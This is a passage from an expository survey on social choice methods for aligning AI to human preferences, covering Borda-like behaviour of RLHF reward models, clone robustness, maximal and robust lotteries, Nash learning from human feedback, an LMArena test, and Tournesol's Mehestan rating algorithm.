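Comparisons alone cannot settle the dispute, because they do not show whether the two large camps like B nearly as much as their favourite or barely more than their last choice. A compromise is also easier to defend for a question about tax law than for a request for a poem, where the system could give different people different poems. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that fit several reward models and sample among the resulting policies, and suggest that these methods would be particularly useful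 for creative work.

When there are only two options, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so favouring options with broad support does little for a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

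As a remedy, they propose that the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each response, so that disagreement shows up as a wide range. They tested this on a dataset that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict between the two. When they also penalised responses with a wide range of scores, the reward model was much less likely to prefer responses produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. But this penalty counts against any answer that people disagree about, so it may also make a chatbot blander.

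### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, with a few words changed or the points in a different order. The number of versions in the data affects the result, even though it depends on how developers generate and filter responses and is little evidence of what anyone prefers.

Suppose we add a response A′ to the compromise profile, and everyone ranks it just below A. A gains 100 points from beating A′, while B and C gain 55 each. The Borda scores become A 190, B 175, C 145 and A′ 90. The highest reward moves from B to A, even though 55 of the 100 people rank both A and A′ below B and C.

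Adding a duplicate alternative can change the winner even if nobody prefers one copy to the other. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, construct a population in which a, b and c have total win rates of 1.59, 1.50 and 1.41. After they add an exact copy of c, b leads a by 2.14 to 2.04. The copy raises b's total more than a's because b usually beats c and a usually loses to it.

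Their repair weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that it represents. An embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers, places each response at a point in this space. The response represents every point closer to it than to any other response in the data. In one of their examples, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a response at (0.9, 1) gives it a weight of 0.395 and reduces the weight of its neighbour at (1, 1) to 0.025. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

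The fit multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the rewards then follow a weighted win rate, in which beating a response counts in proportion to that response's weight. The table applies this to the compromise profile, assuming that A, B and C each represent a third of the space and that A′ takes half of A's third.

| | A | B | C | A′ |
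|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score without A′ | 90 | 120 | 90 | |
| Borda score with A′ | 190 | 175 | 145 | 90 |
| Weighted win rate without A′ | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.47 | |
| Weighted win rate with A′ | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

B wins again, but A has gained from its clone. If A′ took more than 60% of A's third, A would win. This does not contradict the theorem of Procaccia and colleagues, which assumes that people value nearby responses almost equally. Under that assumption, they prove that adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the existing rewards by as little as we like, and that the new response receives almost the same reward as its neighbour. If A and A′ were nearly identical, each person would choose between them almost at random. With an even split, both would have a weighted win rate of 0.47, and the rates for B and C would not change. The classical clone test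 is more demanding because it also covers clones that people clearly tell apart, such as A and A′ in the table.

They also tried the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, those focused on art did. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards both times. The example was chosen to show the problem and used only one prompt and simulated annotators, so it is weak evidence of how often near-duplicates distort real reward models.

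The guarantee also depends on the embedding, the measure of distance and the boundaries of the response space. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers must now decide which responses count as close, instead of finding duplicates. If an embedding reflects wording more than meaning, an answer and its negation could be neighbours and share one weight. The method also gives a large weight to a response in an otherwise empty region, even if no sensible answer belongs there.

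### Unanimous preferences that the reward model reverses

The Borda count never ranks a response below one that everyone likes less. A Bradley–Terry fit has the same property if it can score each response separately. But a practical reward model must also score responses that weren't in its training data. It therefore computes every score from the same set of parameters, so changing one score changes others.

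*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, which it calls linear social choice. Each response has a list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Each person also ranks responses by a weighted sum, with their own weights. The paper proves that fitting one common set of weights can reverse a unanimous preference under the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

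The counterexample uses three responses, a, b and c, whose values on two features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two-thirds of people value both features equally, so they rank the responses a, b, c. The other third dislike the first feature and ignore the second, so they rank them c, b, a. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.47 and the second a weight of zero. The counterexample then adds a slightly shifted copy of each response, with the copy of c at (−0.001, 0.0015). Everyone prefers this copy to c, the first group because it gains more on the second feature than it loses on the first, and the second group because it has less of the first feature. But the copies hardly change the fitted weights, so the reward model still scores almost entirely by the first feature and ranks the copy below c.

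Giving more weight to the second feature would correct this mistake, but it would worsen the fit's predictions for the many comparisons among a, b, c and their copies. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the situation to a limited budget. Disagreement between people keeps the weights from growing without limit, so the fit favors comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features, and it can get a unanimous preference about a small difference wrong. They show that this can happen even with only one person if the developer caps the size of the weights, although that person's own weights would rank every response correctly.

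The problem persists with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result to polynomials of any fixed degree, and to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. They conjecture that it also holds for deeper networks and transformers. These results show that for each model size there is a dataset on which the model fails, which is weaker than showing that models of every size fail on the same dataset. For example, the counterexample for polynomials of degree 2 needs eight responses, which a polynomial of higher degree could score correctly.

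Complete agreement is also rare among large numbers of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the voters are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, where a language model compares responses according to such principles. A reward model could then prefer a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another. They prove that a linear reward model respects unanimity if the feature differences between compared responses cover all directions evenly and have the same length, provided at least two voters have different weights. Developers can easily rescale the lengths, but covering all directions evenly may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

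Ge and colleagues take a different approach and replace the loss with a voting rule. Their rule considers only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. At least one always exists, because each person's own ranking qualifies. From those responses that can come first in such a ranking, the rule picks the one that wins the most majority contests. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on down the list. They prove that the rule has four properties:

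- It never reverses a unanimous preference.
- If the majority preferences on all pairs form a consistent ranking, and a linear reward can produce that ranking, the rule returns it.
- A response that more than half of people rank first comes first.
- Moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose.

The separate unanimity condition is necessary because a rule that uses only the direction of each majority treats 51 votes out of 100 the same as all 100. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule of this kind reverses a unanimous preference on some profile. Their rule runs efficiently, and developers could estimate the majorities from a sample of comparisons. But its guarantees cover only the responses on the list, while a reward model mostly scores new ones. Ge and colleagues present it as a theoretical result and do not claim that it would train better chatbots.

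### Voting rules learned by neural networks

A designer can train a neural network to pick winners from voters' preferences, instead of choosing a rule and proving things about it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reviews this work. Some researchers train networks to copy rules that are slow to compute exactly, such as Kemeny's rule, which finds the ranking that disagrees least with voters' pairwise preferences. Others train networks to maximise a measure such as average utility, and Anil and Bao found that these networks beat classical rules on the measure they were trained to maximise. Early networks often behaved like the Borda count even when researchers had trained them to copy a different rule.

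The review describes the good properties of such rules as "learned—but fragile". Hornischer and Terzopoulou found that networks could predict a rule's winners accurately while often violating the conditions that define it, particularly on profiles unlike their training data. This is probably because these conditions matter most in rare cases. A network that matches a rule in 99 of 100 typical elections may never have seen the kind of profile the rule's guarantee depends on. Many conditions also compare two profiles, such as those before and after one voter changes their mind, but training usually presents profiles one at a time.

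Adding training examples chosen to illustrate a condition did not reliably fix this. Hornischer and Terzopoulou had more success penalising violations directly during training, which produced new rules quite different from any classical one. Designers can also build some properties into the network's structure. For example, a network that processes ballots as an unordered set treats all voters equally, whatever it learns.

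Classical rules can do badly in practice too. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson found that some well-known rules for electing several winners frequently violate desirable conditions on realistic profiles. Networks trained for a particular population could violate them less often, but that advantage may disappear when the population changes. The review lists this problem and the certification of learned rules as open. Developers of reward models could also choose a voting rule through the training loss, instead of getting the Borda count by default. The review describes smooth losses that approximate the Copeland and Kemeny rules.

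## Maximal lotteries and robust lotteries

A reward model gives each response one score, so it always ranks the responses, even when majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. A maximal lottery instead gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other option or mix of options beats the lottery on average in pairwise votes. Germain Kreweras proposed a first version in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984. Maximal lotteries are immune to exact clones, and when each person supplies one comparison, no rule has a better worst-case guarantee on average utility. Their main weakness, which robust lotteries attempt to fix, is that a small change in the population can greatly change the probabilities.

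### The lottery as the solution of a game

Two players each secretly pick an option. The player whose option wins the pairwise vote gains the pairwise margin, and the other player loses the same amount. In the cyclic profile (40 people rank A, B, C; 35 rank B, C, A; 25 rank C, A, B), A beats B by 0.30, B beats C by 0.50 and C beats A by 0.20. As in rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks the same option loses to an opponent who notices. A player can avoid this by picking at random, with probabilities chosen so that the opponent can't win on average. In this profile, that lottery picks A with probability 0.5, B with 0.2 and C with 0.3. The table shows its average gain or loss against each option.

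| Opponent picks | When the lottery draws A | When it draws B | When it draws C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 × −0.30 = −0.06 | 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 | 0 | 0.3 × −0.50 = −0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 × −0.20 = −0.10 | 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

No single option gains anything against this lottery, so no mix of options can either. In general, a lottery p is maximal if

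Σ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every option y,

where the sum runs over all options x, and M(x, y) is the pairwise margin of x over y. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that at least one such lottery exists. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, add that there is exactly one whenever the number of voters is odd.

In a cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B beats C by 75 to 25, but C gets a higher probability than B because only C beats A, the option the lottery picks most often.

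A maximal lottery gives a Condorcet winner probability 1 if there is one, so it always picks B in the compromise profile. With two options, a 51 to 49 majority wins every time. A maximal lottery therefore doesn't give each group a probability that matches its size, unlike some methods for training on preferences.

The rule isn't strategyproof either. Suppose one of the 35 people who rank B, C, A reports C, B, A instead. The margin of B over C falls from 0.50 to 0.48, and the probabilities become 49.0% for A, 20.4% for B and 30.6% for C. By ranking B lower, this person has made B, their favourite, more likely to win and A, their last choice, less likely.

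### Consistency and clones

The strongest theoretical argument for using chance rests on two conditions that seem harmless. Population-consistency requires that if two separate electorates would choose the same lottery, the combined electorate must be able to choose it too. Cloning-consistency requires that adding clones of an option, or changing how voters rank the clones among themselves, does not change the probability of any other option.

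Each condition is easy to meet alone. The Borda count satisfies the first but fails the second. Ranked pairs accepts majorities one at a time, from the largest margin to the smallest, and skips any that would complete a cycle. This rule, which Delemazure includes among those that are independent of exact clones, satisfies the second condition but fails the first. Brandl and Brandt prove that no rule can meet both conditions without using chance.

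Maximal lotteries meet both. They also satisfy composition-consistency, a stricter version of the second, which requires clones to divide their joint probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. Brandl and Brandt prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies population-consistency and composition-consistency, given four mild background conditions. One of these is that duplicating the whole electorate changes nothing.

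Two other rules show that neither condition is redundant. The first draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice, which satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. The second cubes every margin before solving the game, which satisfies composition-consistency but not population-consistency. In the cyclic profile, this second rule gives A 78%, B 5% and C 17%.

Brandl, Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig first proved the characterisation in 2016, in a model that included only the share of the population holding each ranking. The 2026 version covers electorates with a finite number of voters and needs a weaker continuity condition. It still assumes an unlimited supply of possible options. If the supply is finite, other rules can satisfy both conditions, although any lottery they choose is still approximately maximal.

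In the previous section, adding A′ to the compromise profile, with everyone ranking it just below A, moved the highest reward from B to A. The maximal lottery still picks B with certainty, because B also beats A′. If A′ were added to the cyclic profile, it would get no probability and the other three options would keep their 50%, 20% and 30%.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model samples its responses at random, so a lottery over responses is a policy. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that Munos and colleagues proposed, applies the game to policies. Developers train a preference model to predict, given two responses, how often people prefer the first. Two policies compete by answering the same prompt, and training searches for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. This is a Nash equilibrium strategy, meaning that if both players use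 it, neither can gain by switching.

For one prompt with a fixed list of responses, the result is the maximal lottery. The payoff in one game is the chance of winning, and in the other it is the pairwise margin. Hollender and Kraiczy note that each payoff is a rescaled version of the other, so the best strategies are the same.

A real chatbot can give far too many responses for developers to solve the game exactly. Halpern and colleagues explain that Nash learning instead approaches the equilibrium through self-play, training the model against opponents made from its own earlier versions. Developers also penalise both players for moving away from the original model, much as in RLHF. With this penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

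*Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which introduced the method, argued that Nash learning can produce more varied responses than training on rewards. This is plausible when majority preferences form a cycle. But when one response beats each of the others, the method without its penalty gives only that response, so any variety comes from the penalty.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that the method is too pessimistic because it prepares for an adversary that picks the most damaging opposing policy, and no such adversary exists when someone asks a chatbot for help. Preparing for one is still useful, because it could pick the policy with the highest average utility, so the trained policy has to do reasonably well against that policy too.

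### How much average utility each rule can lose

Gölz and colleagues turned this answer into a guarantee about distortion, the worst-case loss of average utility. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with the same β. The rule can use unlimited comparisons but not the utilities behind them. The table gives their bounds for large β.

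| | No limit on distance from the original model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries and Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Borda count and RLHF | at least about β, at most of order β² | at least exponential in β, and unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Any rule, with one comparison per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |

The exact figure for maximal lotteries is

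(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. The upper bound for the Borda count is the square of this, or 1.17 and 6.42.

The Borda count does much better here than in the classical setting, where people never choose at random and its distortion has no upper limit. Random choices help because their frequencies contain some information about how strong people's preferences are. As β grows, choices become more predictable and this information disappears.

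#### The sandwich argument

The difficulty is that the chance of preferring x to y depends on the utilities through an S-shaped curve, so averaging the choices doesn't average the utilities. Gölz and colleagues get around this by sandwiching the curve between two linear expressions. When β is 5, a person with utilities u and v for two options prefers the first with a probability that exceeds one half by

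- at least 0.49u − 1.25v, and
- at most 1.25u − 0.49v.

The curve is steepest where the utilities are equal, and its tangent there has slope 1.25. A straight line from that point to the point on the curve where the utility gap is 1 has slope 0.49. For gaps between 0 and 1, the curve lies below the tangent and above the second line. For gaps between -1 and 0, this order is reversed.

Because both bounds are linear, they also hold when u and v are averages over the whole population. The maximal lottery never loses on average to any alternative, so it wins at least half of its comparisons with the option that has the highest average utility. By the upper bound, 1.25 times the lottery's average utility minus 0.49 times the best option's is then at least zero, so the best option's average utility is at most 2.53 times the lottery's.

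The Borda count has a weaker guarantee because it compares its winner with the best option only indirectly, by measuring both against an average competitor. The proof therefore has to use the sandwich twice, which squares the factor.

#### Why no rule can do better

The matching lower bound comes from a population whose comparisons give no information about which option is better. Suppose β is 5, and 9.2% of people value one option, a, at 1 and every other option at 0. The other 90.8% value a at 0 and every other option at 0.04. The minority almost always chooses a, while the majority chooses against it only slightly more often than not. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits evenly.

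On average, a is worth 0.092, about 2.5 times as much as each other option, which is worth 0.036. But the data look like coin tosses, so a rule can only pick a by chance, and with many options it will almost always pick a different one. If each person made several comparisons, a more sophisticated rule might detect that some people always choose the same option. Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower bound still holds for any rule that, with m options, gives at most a 1/m chance to an option that loses every pairwise vote. The Borda count and maximal lotteries are both such rules.

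#### Staying close to the original model

RLHF does much worse when the new policy must stay near the original one. In one example with β = 10, almost everyone values response a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, but three people in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, which almost always wins. Because of the few people who prefer b, it beats c about 3.5 times in 10,000, while a beats c about 2.7 times. The reward model therefore scores b above a.

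This matters when the chatbot cannot learn to give c. Suppose the original model almost never writes c and splits its responses evenly between a and b. If the limit lets the chatbot choose freely between those two but not make c common, RLHF selects b, even though the average utility of a is 0.1, more than 300 times that of b (0.0003). Nash learning selects a, because it compares the two directly and about 73% of people's choices favour a.

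The example depends on a mismatch between the data, where c appears throughout, and the original model, which hardly ever produces c. Developers often generate the compared responses with the model they are training, which makes such an extreme mismatch less likely. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the data and the model match exactly. The only known lower bound in that case is the milder one of about β.

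RLHF's distortion becomes unbounded when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. This result also applies to AI leaderboards that fit a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its choice of pairs could affect which model comes first.

### Small changes that move the lottery

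Suppose 49 people rank A, B, C, another 32 rank B, C, A, and 19 rank C, A, B. A beats B by 36 votes, B beats C by 62, and C beats A by 2. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 62%, B 2% and C 36%. If two people move from the second group to the first, A beats C by 51 to 49 and becomes the Condorcet winner, so its probability rises from 62% to 100%.

If only one person moves, A and C tie. Every lottery that gives C between 0 and 38% and the rest to A is then maximal, so the rule does not pick a single lottery. Ranked pairs elects A in all three cases, because it skips the tiny majority for C over A whenever there is a cycle. Adding chance therefore makes the result less stable in this example, though ranked pairs must change its winner abruptly on other profiles, as must any rule that follows the majority between two options.

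Near-clones can cause the same kind of jump. Suppose 505 of 1,000 people prefer A to B, so the lottery gives A 100%. Someone then adds A′, a slight variation on A. Ten people rank A above B and B above A′, and everyone else ranks A and A′ next to each other. One of Delemazure's measures of how close two options are to being clones is the share of voters who would have to be removed to make them exact clones, which here is only 1%. B beats A′ by 505 to 495. If A′ also beats A by 510 to 490, there is a cycle, and the lottery gives A 25%, A′ 25% and B 50%.

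In such a cycle, the maximal lottery depends only on the ratios between the three margins, so making all three a thousand times smaller does not change it. Halpern and colleagues therefore warn that near-clones can change a maximal lottery no matter how close they are to exact clones. The weighted reward model of Procaccia and colleagues avoids this problem as long as people value similar responses almost equally. A guarantee that covers only exact clones is of limited use for language models, which mostly produce paraphrases.

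A change in the mix of groups has a similar effect. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three AI models and two groups of users. Among English speakers, model 1 beats each of the other two by 0.6, and model 2 beats model 3 by 0.6. Spanish speakers agree, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by 0.6, so their preferences form a cycle. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, the maximal lottery always picks model 1. If they cast 49%, it gives models 1 and 3 a 49.5% chance each.

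### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues respond by choosing a lottery that does well across many possible populations. They start with an ambiguity set, a collection of all the tables of pairwise margins that the designer considers plausible. A robust lottery maximises

V(p) = the smallest value of Σ p(x) M(x, y), over all options y and all margin tables M in the set.

If the set contains only one table, the robust lottery is the ordinary maximal lottery. In the example with English and Spanish speakers, suppose the designer wants a guarantee for each group. The table gives each lottery's win rate against its strongest opponent, where 50% is the highest possible guarantee.

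| Lottery over models 1, 2 and 3 | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 only | 50% | 20% |
| One third each | 30% | 50% |
| Two thirds, one third, none (robust) | 40% | 40% |

The first two lotteries are the maximal lotteries for the separate groups. Compared with using model 1 alone, the robust lottery doubles the guarantee for Spanish speakers and lowers it by ten points for English speakers. Surprisingly, it leaves out model 3, which Spanish speakers prefer to model 1, and includes model 2, which loses to model 1 in both groups. Model 2 helps because it beats model 3, the model that beats model 1 by the most among Spanish speakers.

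#### Choosing the set and computing the lottery

In the version that Khalaf and colleagues compute, each group's margins are fixed and only the groups' shares of the population are uncertain. A number ρ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the population may shift from some groups to others. When ρ is 0, the shares stay as they are in the data. When ρ is 1, any mix is possible, including one made up entirely of the smallest group. If ρ is no larger than the smallest group's share, the worst case against a given opponent is

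the average margin − ρ × (the best group's margin − the worst group's margin).

So ρ works as a price on unequal treatment.

The best lottery is the solution of a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly. The unknowns are the lottery's probabilities and a guaranteed margin t, and the goal is to make t as large as possible. When ρ is 1, the main constraint is that the lottery's margin against every opponent, in every group, must be at least t. For smaller values of ρ, there are infinitely many possible mixes, but a transformation called duality replaces them with a finite list of constraints. The program's size grows with the number of models times the number of groups. Designers can also add linear limits, such as a maximum average cost per request.

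#### What the method guarantees

Khalaf and colleagues prove that robust lotteries keep several good properties of maximal lotteries. If an option wins every pairwise vote under every table in the set, it gets probability 1. If one option does better than another against every opponent in every table, the worse one gets probability 0. Adding clones that are no better than the original against any opponent leaves every other option's probability unchanged. This last result covers exact copies and old versions of an AI model, but not a variant like A′ above, which beat the original.

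Robust lotteries lose population-consistency, one of the two conditions that single out maximal lotteries. A lottery can be the best choice for each of two ambiguity sets but not for a combination of them. Khalaf and colleagues argue that the condition does not suit a worst-case rule, because combining the sets can change which case is worst. They prove a weaker guarantee that if one lottery is best for both sets, the worst-case margin for the combination is at least the weighted average of the margins for the two sets.

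They also give a formula for choosing ρ when the only uncertainty comes from sampling. For K groups, n votes and a permitted failure rate δ, it is

ρ = √(K/n) + √((2/n) log(2/δ)).

With four groups, 37,109 votes and a failure rate of 5%, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.025, and the resulting lottery wins at least 45% of comparisons against any opponent in the true population. A much larger ρ needs a different justification, such as an expected change in who uses the system or a moral view that small groups deserve equal protection. The formula also assumes that each group's margins are known exactly, but they rarely are.

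#### The test on LMArena

LMArena is a later name for Chatbot Arena. Khalaf and colleagues used votes cast there between April 17 and July 25, 2025, and kept 23 models with enough comparisons. They divided the votes by prompt language because the data contained no other information about the voters. There were 26,172 votes on English prompts, 4,842 on Polish, 3,530 on Russian and 2,565 on Chinese.

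The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery, with ρ set to 1, split it among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, increasing ρ improved the win rate in the worst-served group and slightly reduced it in the best-served ones. It also made the estimates more reliable. The ordinary lottery's win rate was about 6 points lower on the held-out votes than on the votes used to choose it, while the robust lottery's was only about 2 points lower. All of these models were available by July 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the mix doesn't show which models people would prefer now.

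The evidence that language groups want different models is weaker than the total number of votes suggests. The groups disagreed most over whether Gemini 2.0 Flash or Opus 4 was better. Votes on English prompts favoured Opus 4, while votes on Chinese, Polish and Russian prompts favoured Gemini. But there were only 5 direct comparisons on Chinese prompts, 10 on Russian and 17 on Polish, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The improvement on held-out votes is better evidence, because random differences should not carry over to new data.

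Someone must also choose the groups, and a robust lottery protects only the groups chosen. Language was the only label available here, but age or occupation might divide users more sharply. A high ρ also makes manipulation easier. When ρ is 1, a group's influence doesn't depend on its size, so someone with a few thousand fake accounts could outnumber the real Chinese-language voters and affect the whole result, even though those accounts would make up less than a tenth of the total.

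### Different lotteries for different groups

A robust lottery still gives everyone the same mix. If a system knows something about its users, it can give different groups different lotteries. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, observe that Nash learning's guarantee covers the average utility of the whole population, but not of any particular group. They propose a method that achieves the same distortion bound, roughly β/2 for large β, simultaneously for every group on a list.

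This is simple if nobody belongs to more than one group, since developers can solve a separate game for each group. But a user might be both over 60 and a parent, and can only receive one response. The method keeps a lottery for each group and gives each user a weighted mix of the lotteries for all their groups. After every comparison, it adjusts the lotteries and weights for the groups the person belongs to. The data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but quickly as groups become very small.

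Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, then measured how satisfied six overlapping groups would have been. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. It averaged 1.12 with a lottery that gave each coffee an equal chance, so the worst-served group would have been better off with a random coffee than with Nash learning. Nash learning raised average satisfaction across the population but lowered it in several groups.

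In a second test, a language model played different personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The new method scored 1.07, Nash learning scored 1.36, and giving each answer an equal chance scored 1.74. Equal chances did worst partly because two of the six answers were wrong. The researchers picked the coffee groups by judgment after looking at some of the data, so the size of the improvement may not be typical. The method also requires knowing each user's groups, and it can't help when the whole population must share one outcome.

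### Deciding by chance

People may refuse to accept a collective decision made by random draw. A city that chose a hospital's site this way would have to tell the losing neighbourhood that a different draw would have put the hospital there. Residents would also have to trust that the draw was honest, and officials who disliked the result would have a reason to ask for another draw.

Defenders can reply that maximal lotteries use chance only when there is no Condorcet winner. In that case, a majority prefers some other option to whichever one is chosen, so a rule without chance also has to overrule a majority. Cycles may be uncommon in practice, and on LMArena's pooled votes the maximal lottery chose a single model with certainty. This reply is weaker for robust lotteries, which mixed four models on the same data.

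The objection is weaker when a decision is repeated many times than when it is made once. A chatbot answers millions of requests, so if one kind of response has a 30% probability, about 30% of responses will be of that kind, and no single draw is binding. Users may still complain if the same question gets conflicting answers on different days. A leaderboard doesn't require a random draw at all. Khalaf and colleagues treat the models with positive probability as a top tier, from which a company or a user can choose.

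The case for a lottery is weaker when there is a single important decision. In the example with groups of 49, 32 and 19, the lottery could pick C, which 49 people rank last and 81 like less than B. Two changed votes would have removed C's chance entirely. That would be hard to explain to the public after the draw. Ranked pairs gives a definite answer in such cases and is also immune to exact clones. But it lacks population-consistency, so two districts that would each choose the same option may choose a different one when they vote together.

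## Tournesol's limits on each contributor's influence

Maximal and robust lotteries both treat every vote as genuine. Tournesol, an online platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos, cannot, because anyone can open an account. It combines the comparisons into one score per video and recommends the videos with high scores. To stop fake accounts from deciding the result, it limits how far any one contributor can move a score. This limit protects even videos that no honest person has rated, but it also reduces the influence of small groups of honest people, and it depends on a separate system that sets how much each account's vote counts.

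### Few ratings, private scales and hostile accounts

Lê Nguyên Hoang, a scientist at the Swiss university EPFL who also makes science videos, co-founded Tournesol. VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* quotes his worries about recommendation algorithms and troll campaigns. He and a few friends built the platform in their spare time, and in April 2021 they set up a non-profit association to support it.

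Contributors' judgments are hard to combine because each person rates only a tiny fraction of the videos, on a private scale, and because some accounts are hostile. Someone who watches only excellent lectures may give a good one a low score, while someone who watches mostly poor ones may give the same lecture the top score. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, point out that the median, the usual defence against extreme reports, fails when ratings are scarce, because if only one account has rated a video, the median is that account's rating.

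The first of the two proposed requirements, Lipschitz resilience, limits each voter's influence. A rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if removing all of one voter's ratings changes each final score by at most L. Ten hostile voters can then move a score by at most 10L, however extreme their ratings are and however few honest people have rated the item. If votes carry different weights, L limits the change per unit of weight. The median does not meet this requirement for any L, even with many voters, because one extra vote can move it across a gap between ratings.

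The second requirement, sparse unanimity, concerns accuracy, because a rule that gave every video a score of zero would pass the first. Suppose that all voters agree about the videos, but each rates only some of them and stretches or shifts the scores in their own way. The rule must recover the shared scores, up to one common stretch and shift, provided that each video has enough raters and that any two voters have rated at least two of the same videos without giving them all the same score.

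### Why normalising each voter separately fails

Rescaling each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1, then taking the median for each video, can fail to correct for private scales, as the table shows. All 100 voters agree that videos A, B, C and D deserve 0, 1, 2 and 6. The first 60 rate generously and have not seen D. The other 40 use a wider scale and have not seen A.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
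| Shared true scores | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Ratings from 60 voters | 4 | 5 | 6 | |
| Ratings from 40 voters | | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| The 60 voters, rescaled | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| The 40 voters, rescaled | | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Median of the rescaled ratings | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

C ties with D, although everyone would put D far ahead. C got top marks from the 60 voters only because it was the best video they had seen. Adding more voters in the same proportions would not correct this.

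Allouah and colleagues prove that the problem is general. In their construction, each voter rates video 1, video 2 and one other video, and each video's true score is its number. After rescaling, the other video gets a 1 from its raters whether it is video 3 or video 1,000. As the number of videos grows, the correlation between the results and the true scores falls to zero. The theorem covers any reasonable way of normalising each voter's ratings separately, followed by any of a broad class of rules that combine ratings one video at a time, including the mean and the median. A rule that achieves sparse unanimity must therefore use other people's ratings to interpret each person's scale.

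### The Mehestan algorithm

Mehestan, the algorithm that Allouah and colleagues designed, does this in four steps. The numbers continue the example.

1. It rescales each voter's ratings to run from 0 to 1, as in the table.
2. It compares the gaps between videos that two voters have both rated. The gap between B and C is 0.5 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. Each member of the second group therefore proposes multiplying the first group's scores by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, while the first group's own members propose 1. The average is 0.76. The same calculation gives the second group a factor of 1.9.
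3. It compares the levels of the stretched scores. The first group now gives B and C 0.38 and 0.76, and the second gives them 0 and 0.38. Averaging the proposed shifts moves the first group down by 0.15 and the second up by 0.23.
4. It combines the adjusted scores for each video. Both groups now agree on B and C, and the results are −0.15, 0.23, 0.61 and 2.13. D's lead over C is four times C's lead over B, just as in the true scores.

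The second and third steps give attackers a new opportunity. A hostile account could propose a tiny scale for someone it disagrees with, making that person seem almost indifferent between all the videos. To limit this, Mehestan finds a resistant centre of the proposals, pulls in any that lie too far from it, and then takes the average. The permitted distance grows with the number of voters, so once enough people take part, the result is the ordinary mean.

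Each account can affect a video's final score by rating the video, by changing other people's scales and by shifting other people's levels. Mehestan limits these effects to L/7, L/7 and 5L/7 respectively, which add up to L.

Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan satisfies both requirements. The number of raters per video that guarantees sparse unanimity is

(8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest nonzero gap)².

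In the example, this is 288/L, or 2,880 raters for each video when L is 0.1. This number is sufficient, but Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could work with fewer. They also conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can meet the stronger requirement of recovering a preference shared by only a majority of sufficiently active voters.

### The quadratically regularised median

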